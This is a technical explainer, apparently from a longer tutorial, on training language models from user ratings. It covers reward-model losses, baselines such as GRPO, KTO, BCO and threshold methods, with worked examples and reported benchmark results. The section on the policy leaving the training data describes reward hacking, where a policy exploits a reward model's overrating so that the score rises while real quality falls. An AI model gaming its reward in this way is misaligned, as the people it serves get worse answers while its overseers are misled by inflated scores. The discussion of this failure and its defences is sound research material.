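The prompts in step 2 don't need ratings, so a small rated set can support training on a much larger set of prompts. The reward model has to learn that some prompts get higher ratings than others, but nobody has to compute V(x).

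### Three losses for three kinds of rating

For thumbs, write t = 1 for a thumbs-up and t = 0 for a thumbs-down. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

−t log σ(s(x,y)) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s(x,y)))

If a share q of people approve of a response, the average of this loss is lowest when σ(s) = q. The score s is then the log-odds of approval and σ(s) is the approval rate, so either can be used as the reward.

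For stars treated as numbers, the loss is squared error:

(s(x,y) − stars)²

Its average is lowest when s is the mean number of stars. Using the mean assumes that every star is worth the same, as regression on rating gaps does. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to such arithmetic because a response rated one star out of five is not meaningfully a fifth as good as one rated five.

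An ordinal model uses only the order of the stars. For five stars it places four cut-points, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < c₄, on the scale of s, and learns them together with the network. The probability of more than k stars is

P(stars > k) = σ(s(x,y) − c_k)

and the probability of exactly k stars is P(stars > k − 1) − P(stars > k). The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual rating. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies learned cut-points to graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", so that nobody has to set the distances between grades by hand.

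Suppose that the cut-points are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and that a response has a score of 1:

| Stars (k) | Probability of more than k stars | Probability of exactly k stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.622 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.269 |

If the user gives four stars, the loss is −log 0.354 ≈ 1.04. For a rating of k stars, the slope of the log-probability with respect to s is 1 − P(stars > k − 1) − P(stars > k). Here that is 1 − 0.622 − 0.269 = 0.109, so training raises the score slightly. If the user gives two stars, the loss is 2.63 and the slope is 1 − 0.953 − 0.881 = −0.834, so training lowers the score, with a slope almost eight times as large in magnitude.

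Training also adjusts the cut-points. If users give five stars to almost anything acceptable, c₄ falls, and a five-star rating becomes weaker evidence of quality. But all raters share the same cut-points unless the developer has enough ratings per person to fit personal ones, so the ordinal model does not by itself correct for strict and lenient raters.

The developer can use either s or the expected number of stars as the reward in reinforcement learning. The expected number of stars is 1 plus the sum of the middle column, or 3.72 in the example. Unlike s, it levels off near the top of the scale. Raising s from 1 to 2 adds 0.53 expected stars, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.10.

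### Why the prompt value drops out

Step 4 follows the gradient of the objective J. For one prompt, this gradient is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of

[ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ] × ∇ log π(y|x)

Subtracting any number b(x) from the bracket leaves the average unchanged, provided that b(x) depends only on the prompt:

Σ_y π(y|x) b(x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x)

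= b(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The first line holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π, and the second because probabilities always sum to one. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so the average update is the same whether or not the developer subtracts it. At the optimal policy the bracket equals V(x) for every response, so by the same proof the average update is zero. The policy therefore settles at the optimum even if the developer doesn't know V(x).

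The proof works only if the responses come from π, because the weight π(y|x) then cancels the denominator. If the responses come from an old log, the sum is generally not zero, and V(x) matters again.

A baseline b(x) still greatly affects the noise. Take the earlier example with three responses of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Suppose that training adjusts one logit per response, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. At the first step the log-ratios are all zero. Sampling the first response changes its logit by 0.5 times the reward, and sampling either of the others changes the first response's logit by −0.5 times the reward. So the change is 0 or −0.5, each half the time, and the average is −0.25.

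If every rating is 3 higher, each sample changes the logit by 1.5 or −2. The average change is still −0.25, but the spread is seven times as large, so the developer needs 49 times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting the average reward removes the noise in this case, because every sample then changes the logit by −0.25.

### The mean of a group as the baseline

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, estimates the baseline with an additional network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and subtracting their mean score from each response's score. If four responses score 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.5, the mean is 3 and the differences are −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Training then makes the first response less likely and the last two more likely.

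Strictly, the two-line proof does not cover the group mean, because that mean depends on the response being judged. The proof does cover the mean of the other three responses, and subtracting that instead gives −1.33, 0, 0.67 and 0.67. These are 4/3 times the values obtained with the group mean, so using the group mean only shortens the step.

Subtracting either mean also cancels any error that the reward model makes equally on all responses to a prompt. *PaTaRM* (2025), which uses GRPO with a learned reward model, notes that comparing responses within a group removes the need for absolute labels. A reward model trained on comparisons is just as usable here, even though its scores have no fixed zero point.

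The compute goes mainly to sampling, since the policy must write every response token by token and the reward model must score it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. They sampled four responses per prompt and used the mean reward of the other three as each response's baseline. This took 64 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 50 for PPO and 16 for DPO. Training a reward model on ratings took another 24 hours.

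If scores can only be 0 or 1 and the thumbs-up rate is 0.1, all four responses sampled for a prompt get the same score 66 per cent of the time, and the prompt contributes no update. A reward model's fractional scores rarely tie, but small differences between them may only be errors. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a pair of responses that scored 3.00 and 3.02 gets as much weight in the update as a pair that scored 1 and 5.

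Erasing the size of the gaps also removes information needed to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other. A single network serves all prompts, and improving it on one can make it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27 per cent had a higher loss than before training. They prove that no method that uses only which response won can always choose the best policy, because that information does not show whether correcting dangerous medical advice matters more than improving the wording of two other answers.

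Ratings measure the strength of a preference, but Whitfill and Slocum don't recommend stars. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for each of more than 25,000 pairs. Rewards fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than rewards fitted only to which response people chose. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal, though the test favours the model trained on amounts because both models had to predict amounts.

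### Probability, log-odds or log-probability

The policy gradient works with any reward, so the developer still has to choose between the interpretations of a thumbs-up described earlier. When approval rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward rises by 0.4 if it is a probability and by 2.2 if it is log-odds, and the larger difference moves the policy further.

Changing β can't make the two scales equivalent. Suppose the developer uses β = 0.5 with probabilities and β = 2.75 with log-odds, so that a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 2.2 in both cases. A further rise from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by 1.2 on the probability scale and by 2.4 on the log-odds scale.

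Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a different scale, the logarithm of the probability. They start from the goal of sampling responses as the reference policy would if it gave only responses that people consider good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × q, where q is the probability that the response is good. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β), so at β = 1 the reward has to be log q. The table gives the difference in reward for three improvements, with the factor by which the odds change at β = 1:

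| Reward | Approval rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.9 | From 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, q | 0.40 (factor 1.5) | 0.40 (factor 1.5) | 0.09 (factor 1.1) |
| Log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)) | 2.20 (factor 9) | 2.20 (factor 9) | 2.40 (factor 11) |
| Log-probability, log q | 1.61 (factor 5) | 0.59 (factor 1.8) | 0.10 (factor 1.1) |

A log-odds reward gives the policy as much for making a good answer nearly perfect as for improving a bad one, while a log-probability reward mostly encourages it to improve poor responses. A developer who only wants the highest share of satisfied users should use the probability itself, because its average over the policy's responses equals that share.

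Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested log-probability as the reward in PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, for helpfulness and harmlessness. They reported better win rates than with the untransformed reward at the same distance from the reference policy. Their reward model was trained on comparisons, which made the method harder to apply because comparisons leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. That constant does not simply carry through a logarithm, so they had to define "good" as better than a chosen reference response. For helpfulness, they estimated the reference response's reward as the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses. A classifier trained on thumbs ratings gives q directly, so it needs no reference response.

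If satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates, the difference distorts q but only shifts the log-odds by a constant. A developer who can estimate both click rates should correct the log-odds before converting them to q.

### Rating-trained against comparison-trained reward models

In the cleanest comparison of ratings and preferences, from 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked paid annotators to rate two responses to each prompt for helpfulness, then choose between them and say how strong their preference was. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the model must score the better response higher.

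| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry on comparisons | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted Bradley–Terry on comparisons | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted Bradley–Terry on pairs rebuilt from the ratings | 92.9 |

Reward models trained on ratings did as well as those trained on comparisons, provided that the comparisons recorded how strongly annotators preferred one response. Further training on comparisons improved a model that had already learned from ratings, but training on pairs reconstructed from those ratings did not. One reason is that annotators still preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs they had rated equally.

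One-point differences are unreliable here because the researchers evaluated several checkpoints of each model on RewardBench and reported the best. The ratings also differed from those in a user log, since each annotator saw both responses while rating and several people judged every pair.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton tested whether the loss itself puts single judgements at a disadvantage. They labelled the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad, then trained an ordinary classifier on the individual responses without the pairings. They used its log-odds to choose the best of 500 responses and compared the results with those of a Bradley–Terry model. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally did better and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer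 than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The labels came from another reward model instead of human annotators, so the study supports the classification loss but doesn't test it on people's ratings.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparisons between responses to different prompts trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to one prompt were similar. The earlier argument against pairing across prompts was about DPO, whereas a reward model can learn that one prompt has higher rewards than another. But it will also learn any differences in the scales raters use, and the simulated annotator in their experiment judged every response on the same scale.

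More recent work uses feedback from users instead of paid annotators. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model classified the user's reply to each response as rejection, correction, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Dropping unclear cases left 186,000 rated responses.

They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with an ordinal loss. The loss turns each label into three yes/no questions, asking whether the label is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and adds up the cross-entropies. The reward is the expected level, from 1 to 4. The table compares the larger model with the best result on each benchmark among eight earlier reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

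| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on two of the seven tests. One of them, the hard part of RM-Bench, measures whether a model can ignore misleading style and length. Peng and colleagues attribute this lead to users complaining about long answers that are wrong, but their model also had a newer base model and different data from its rivals. The rivals also were not all trained on comparisons alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues list ArmoRM among models trained on ratings, and another rival is a version of their own model, which used both ratings and comparisons.

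Peng and colleagues also claim that WildReward's scores are more comparable across prompts. On 948 held-out responses, it was better than the earlier models at separating responses that had pleased users from those that hadn't. The labels for this test came from the same procedure as WildReward's training data, which gave it an advantage. Comparable scores are useful for filtering out bad responses with a single threshold, but they matter less for reinforcement learning that subtracts a group mean.

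The labels are uncertain. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had another language model relabel a sample of the reactions. That model labelled about half of them unclear, and it agreed with the original signal 81 per cent of the time on whether a reaction was positive or negative. A small model trained mostly on the original labels classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise.

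A few bad labels can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels in 572 cases where a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred a proper refusal only 29 per cent of the time, down from 90, but it preferred a helpful answer to an ordinary request 97 per cent of the time, up from 72.

### When the policy leaves the training data

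A reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. This is the main objection to the approach and one of the reasons for the KL penalty. If the reward model overrates some unfamiliar kind of response, the policy will learn to produce more of it. In this failure, called reward hacking, the learned score rises while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one set of prompts and optimised against them on another, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. They measured true quality with a larger, separately trained model. Two existing defences each failed under one of the two optimisation methods. True quality fell under PPO with the defence that separates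 quality from length, and it fell as n grew with the defence that also trains the reward model to generate text.

Their own remedy trains a single network with two outputs, one on comparisons and the other, using squared error, on ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. This did best in both settings. The comparison output alone did about as well as an average of the two, so the ratings appear to help by improving the shared network's representations. Ratings did not help reliably when a separate model was trained on them. Averaging that model's scores with those of a comparison model worked under PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the comparison model alone, because the rating model had too little data to be accurate.

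A larger β keeps the policy closer to familiar responses, and the log-probability scale reduces the gain from raising an already high score, but neither corrects the reward model. To correct it, a developer has to collect ratings of the new policy's responses and refit the reward model, which a product with a steady flow of feedback can do. Peng and colleagues suggest reward models that develop along with new interactions, but leave them to future work.

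A policy trained directly on old ratings, without a reward model, also has to extrapolate to responses that nobody rated. The available results favour sampling fresh responses despite the risk. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to pick the best and worst of several responses and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6 with responses sampled in advance, and to 62.6 with responses from the current policy. The second run chose from eight responses per prompt rather than four, which may explain part of the gap. Peng and colleagues did not attempt full reinforcement learning, citing its cost and instability.

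Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with their best reward model, which combined ratings with comparisons. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests judged by GPT-4, their 70-billion-parameter model rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with REINFORCE and to 58.6 with PPO, while the best DPO run ended at 52.9. Longer answers may explain some of the REINFORCE gain, since that model's responses on another benchmark had grown from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the model's score also rose from 38.1 to 57.6 on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. But scores from a language model cannot establish that users would have given more thumbs-ups.

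## Using one constant for all prompts

Reinforcement learning with a reward model requires a second network and new responses throughout training. An approach that uses less compute trains the policy directly on the logged ratings, one at a time, and replaces V(x) with a single number for a whole batch or dataset. That number is wrong for most prompts, and the harm this does depends on how much the prompts differ and where the ratings came from.

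### The cost in a worked example

The three prompts in the earlier table have thumbs-up rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and with β = 0.5 their prompt values average 0.64. If a developer uses 0.64 for all three, every liked response should become exp((1 − 0.64)/0.5) ≈ 2.05 times as likely, and every disliked response should become exp(−0.64/0.5) ≈ 0.28 times as likely.

| Thumbs-up rate p(x) | Correct factor, liked | Shared factor, liked | Correct factor, disliked | Shared factor, disliked | Total probability with shared factors |
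|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 2.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 2.05 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.88 |

A rare success on the hard prompt gets less than half the increase it should. On the easy prompt, the liked responses alone would need a total probability of 0.9 × 2.05 ≈ 1.85, which is impossible because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

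V(x) for thumbs always lies between 0 and 1, and any shared constant in that range still raises the probability of liked responses and lowers that of disliked ones. The ratio 2.05/0.28 is also correct, at about 7.39 on every prompt. If the log had a rating for every possible response to a prompt, dividing the targets by their total would give exactly the optimal policy.

Real logs often have only one rated response per prompt, so the network can meet a wrong target by changing the probabilities of unrated responses. On the easy prompt, it doubles the probability of the liked response by taking probability from other responses, nine-tenths of which people would have liked just as much. On the hard prompt, it lowers the probability of a disliked response too far and moves that probability to unrated responses, most of which are equally bad.

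### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derive their loss from prospect theory, the account that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave of how people judge gambles. People compare an outcome with a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and become less sensitive as the outcome moves further from the reference point. In KTO the outcome is a response's log-ratio and the reference point is a number z₀. The loss for one example is

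liked: λ_D [1 − σ(β(log-ratio − z₀))]

disliked: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − log-ratio))]

The S-shaped σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original power function, which made training numerically unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the KTO loss to train models that write code.

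In theory, z₀ is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues reuse the ones already in the batch. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response, then average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

z₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σ_i log [π(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i)])

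If the four mismatched log-ratios are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, z₀ is their average, 0.2, for all four examples. If they averaged −0.2, z₀ would be 0. The matching responses would give a worse estimate, because people often rated them for being unusually good or bad, and training has moved their probabilities the most. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They suggest setting z₀ to 0 when the model has already learned to imitate the liked responses. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, averages the divergence over all prompts in the dataset.

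The reference point is only a loose stand-in for V(x). At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so z₀ is 0 for easy and hard prompts alike, whereas V(x) already differs between them. KTO also treats z₀ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, which for one example has the size

λ β σ(β(log-ratio − z₀)) [1 − σ(β(log-ratio − z₀))]

times ∇ log π(y|x). A thumbs-up always pushes the response's probability up and a thumbs-down always pushes it down, whatever the value of z₀. The reference point only decides which examples get the strongest push. The push peaks when the log-ratio equals z₀. At β = 0.1, it falls to 42 per cent of the peak at a distance of 20, and to 3 per cent at a distance of 50.

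A liked response therefore has almost no effect on KTO training once its probability under the policy becomes very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects against mislabelled examples, but can also keep the policy from learning hard, important ones. They recommend a smaller β and more passes over the data if the policy underfits.

### The bar that KTO actually applies

Suppose a share q of people like a response. Raising the response's log-ratio lowers its average loss if qλ_D is greater than (1 − q)λ_U. When the weights λ_D and λ_U are equal, KTO makes the response more likely on every prompt if more than half of people like it, and less likely if most don't.

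If every response to a prompt pleases between 60 and 90 per cent of people, KTO pushes up the probability of each one it is trained on, including the worst. If approval runs from 10 to 40 per cent, it pushes them all down, including the best. The loss also has no target where this push would stop, although its gradient shrinks.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present the majority rule as a strength. They prove that when a majority prefers one response and a minority prefers the other, the optimal DPO policy can still give the minority's favourite more probability, while a KTO update with equal weights always favours the majority's choice. But DPO does this only when the reference policy strongly favours the minority's response, and maximising the penalised objective J then gives the same result. Whether KTO's behaviour is better depends on how much the developer trusts the reference policy.

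The weights λ_D and λ_U are meant for logs with many more ratings of one kind. If n_D examples are liked and n_U disliked, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D n_D)/(λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

With one liked example for every ten disliked, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15, so the liked examples would have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" bases this range on experiments. The range favours learning from good examples, and the paper suggests a ratio below 1 for tasks like preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more. A single pair of weights corrects the balance across the whole dataset but not on each prompt.

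### How KTO compares with DPO

The main experiments used Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues took three sets of comparisons and split each pair into one liked and one disliked example. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' responses against the responses that would be the targets in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual training by imitation.

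When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models the two methods did not differ significantly. The larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. In contrast, DPO without SFT made responses much longer and led models to invent whole conversations.

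To test KTO on imbalanced data, they discarded up to 90 per cent of the liked examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and raised λ_D to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, keeping only one response per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the training data. KTO's win rate was then 63.1 per cent, compared with 65.2 on all the data and 60.0 for DPO. Each figure is uncertain by nearly four points either way. Human judges saw a larger difference between the two methods than GPT-4 did, with win rates of 72.9 per cent for KTO and 62.1 for DPO.

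Changing parts of the loss shows how much z₀ contributes. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks).

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
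| KTO with −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Setting z₀ to 0 lowers KTO's score by about four points on each benchmark, but KTO still beats DPO on both. Replacing the S-shaped loss with a logarithm lowers the scores far more. In these tests, KTO's advantage comes mainly from the shape of the loss and only partly from the constant.

These experiments are an easy test for a shared constant. Researchers split each comparison into two examples, so every prompt has one liked and one disliked response, and liked examples don't come mainly from easy prompts. Randomly discarding liked examples or keeping one response per prompt doesn't change this. In a user log, however, an easy prompt may collect nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down. Richemond and colleagues learn V(x) for each prompt and report better results than KTO.

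### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, with the policy itself as the classifier. Their method, BCO, subtracts one number δ from every score:

liked: −log σ(β × log-ratio − δ)

disliked: −log σ(−(β × log-ratio − δ))

This is the earlier coin-flip model of a thumbs-up, with V(x) = −δ for every prompt.

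Jung and colleagues justify the loss by proving that it is an upper bound on DPO's. Take a liked and a disliked response to the same prompt, and write a for β × log-ratio − δ of the liked one and b for −(β × log-ratio − δ) of the disliked one. In the sum a + b the two δs cancel, which leaves exactly the quantity inside DPO's σ. Multiplying out gives

1/[σ(a)σ(b)] = (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b))

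Without the two middle terms, the right-hand side would be 1/σ(a + b). Those terms are positive, so σ(a)σ(b) is smaller than σ(a + b), and taking negative logarithms gives

−log σ(a + b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(b)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the BCO loss for the two responses. The bound is tightest when e^(−a) + e^(−b) is smallest, which happens when a = b. That makes δ the midpoint between the two values of β × log-ratio.

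Suppose β × log-ratio is 3 for the liked response and 1 for the disliked one. The DPO loss is −log σ(2) ≈ 0.13. With δ = 0, the BCO loss is 1.36, because the classifier wrongly predicts a thumbs-up for the disliked response. With δ = 2, it falls to 0.63. The best δ differs between pairs, but single ratings aren't paired, so BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average β × log-ratio of the liked examples and that of the disliked examples. A moving average over batches keeps δ stable.

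Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO for not letting z₀ go below zero. On responses drawn from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes negative as training changes the policy. It is −0.43 for the optimal policy in the three-response example. BCO's δ can become negative along with this average. BCO's gradient is also largest for a liked response that the policy scores far below δ, whereas KTO's gradient for such a response is close to zero. BCO should therefore learn more from correct ratings of difficult examples, but also be harmed more by wrong ratings.

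Under the coin-flip model, a poorly chosen constant can push the policy to prefer one response over others that are equally good. Suppose that every response to a prompt pleases 90 per cent of people. The log-odds are then 2.2 for every response, so V(x) is 2.2 and the policy shouldn't change. With δ = 0 and β = 0.5, however, the average loss for a rated response is lowest when that response has become 81 times as likely. Training may stop long before that, but it still pushes the policy in that direction.

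### When liked and disliked prompts differ

The proof that BCO bounds DPO needs a liked and a disliked response to the same prompt. The loss can be computed separately on the two sets only if both contain the same mix of prompts. The first version of the BCO paper therefore multiplies the loss of each disliked example by an estimate of

(how common the prompt is among liked examples) / (how common it is among disliked examples)

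If likes and dislikes are equally common overall, this ratio is p(x)/(1 − p(x)). A dislike gets a weight of 9 on a prompt with a thumbs-up rate of 0.9, and 1/9 on a prompt with a rate of 0.1. Each prompt's likes and dislikes then have equal total weight. The disadvantage is that hard prompts count for much less in training.

Jung and colleagues estimated the ratio by turning each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model and training eight logistic regressions to predict whether the prompt came from the liked or the disliked set. They tested the result on UltraFeedback responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Conversational prompts had a balanced mix of the two, but question-answering prompts had mostly thumbs-downs. The table shows how often a trained 1.6-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5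 Turbo's own responses.

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, δ = 0 | 12.2% |
| With the shift δ | 13.8% |
| With reweighting | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

The combined method reached 14.6 per cent with one logistic regression instead of eight. KTO failed to improve the same small model on two of the three datasets built this way. Another experiment varied how unevenly task types supplied liked and disliked examples. At one setting, both KTO and BCO without reweighting left the model worse than SFT had, while reweighted BCO beat SFT at every setting. These tests are closer to a user log than the split comparisons are, and they show that a shared constant can do harm.

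The 2025 version of the paper leaves the reweighting out of the final loss. It tests four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On two sets of comparisons, plain cross-entropy did better than SFT but worse than DPO, and adding δ made it match DPO in most cases. KTO generally did worse than DPO.

HelpSteer2 is a dataset of responses scored for helpfulness, with prompts mostly from conversations that users had shared. Jung and colleagues counted its top score of 4 as a thumbs-up and everything else as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. They trained DPO on pairs built from the same scores, where a response scored 1 counts as good if the other scored 0. Both responses count as bad in BCO's training data, which therefore keeps some of the information about absolute quality that pairing discards.

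This success seems to conflict with the KTO experiments, in which a logarithmic loss did much worse than the S-shaped one. The two sets of experiments used different constants, models and tests, so they don't show which loss is better.

### A median threshold for star ratings and scores

KTO and BCO need likes and dislikes. For stars or numerical scores, Bai and colleagues first choose a threshold τ, normally the median of all scores s in the dataset. A score at or above τ counts as a like and a score below it as a dislike. The loss is cross-entropy with no shift, multiplied by a confidence weight:

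liked: −(1 + c|s − τ|) log σ(β × log-ratio)

disliked: −(1 + c|s − τ|) log σ(−β × log-ratio)

With c = 5 and a threshold of three stars, a five-star response has a weight of 11, a four-star response 6 and a three-star response 1. The right c depends on the scoring scale, since a gap of 0.05 is large for some automatic scorers but tiny for star ratings.

A shared constant gets the direction of every update right for thumbs ratings, but it can get some directions wrong when ratings have more than two levels. Suppose responses to an easy prompt are split evenly between four and five stars, and responses to a hard prompt are split evenly between one and two. A median threshold of 3 labels every response to the easy prompt as good and every response to the hard prompt as bad. At β = 0.5, the correct values of V(x) are 4.72 and 1.72, so the four-star response should lose probability and the two-star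 response should gain it. The threshold therefore mislabels half the responses, and the wrong labels carry a weight of 6.

Bai and colleagues give a theorem showing that, as the number of examples n grows, the trained parameters approach those that minimise the threshold loss on unlimited data, provided that the minimum is unique and the loss is smooth. The theorem also shows that the average error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Both are standard results for this kind of estimator. They concern only the threshold loss, which may have a different best policy from the original objective J.

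The third part is a stronger claim, that the labels match the correct decision rule up to an error that depends only on noise in the scores and sampling error in the threshold. The proof omits the difference between the threshold and V(x). In the example with two prompts, the scores have no noise and unlimited data would give the exact median, so the claimed error is zero, yet half the labels are wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the error caused by a shared constant. Bai and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that one threshold may work poorly when scores vary strongly between prompts, and suggest thresholds that depend on the prompt.

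Their experiments mostly use image generators and automatic scorers. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a set of human comparisons, after converting each image's wins into a score. On three sets of prompts and five scorers, their threshold method had the best average in all 15 cases. The image version of KTO usually came closest, and the margins were small. On one set of prompts, the ImageReward score was 0.14 before training, 0.74 with KTO and 0.76 with the threshold method. Two other methods, AlignProp and DSPO, have exactly the same scores as the untrained model on two of the three prompt sets, which suggests that something went wrong in running them.

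The choice of threshold had a larger effect than the choice between the two methods. Moving the threshold from the median to the 70th percentile lowered the ImageReward score on the Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.67 to 0.38, while moving it to the 30th percentile made almost no difference.

Bai and colleagues also tested scores that did not come from comparisons, using a reward model's scores of images for 10,000 prompts. The threshold method raised Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.14 to 0.35 on ImageReward, while imitating only the above-threshold images raised it to 0.23. For Meissonic, a newer model that started at 0.82, the threshold method and imitation were nearly equal at 0.94 and 0.92. No human rated the final images in any of these tests.

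### Learning from likes alone or dislikes alone

Some logs contain almost only one kind of rating. With likes alone, a developer can train the model to imitate the liked responses, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO on liked examples did about as well as SFT, averaging 31.1 over six benchmarks against 29.7 for SFT.

Dislikes alone are harder to use, because lowering the probability of bad text doesn't determine what should replace it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, add a penalty that holds the policy to the reference policy everywhere else. For dislikes alone, their method maximises

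−w × (average log π of disliked responses) − k × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where w and k are weights. The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in J, and averages over responses from the reference policy. With likes as well, the objective gains a term that rewards the average log π of the liked responses, so the developer can set the influence of each kind of rating separately.

If the rated responses came from the reference policy and each prompt contributes dislikes in proportion to its true dislike rate, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of disliked responses by 1 − w/k, where w is counted per rated response. It leaves the liked ones alone, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At w/k = 0.865, this is the optimal policy for thumbs at β = 0.5. No estimate of V(x) is needed, because the network learns from samples of the reference policy which other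 responses should keep their probability. If w exceeds k, the objective has no maximum, and training can keep pushing the probabilities of disliked responses towards zero.

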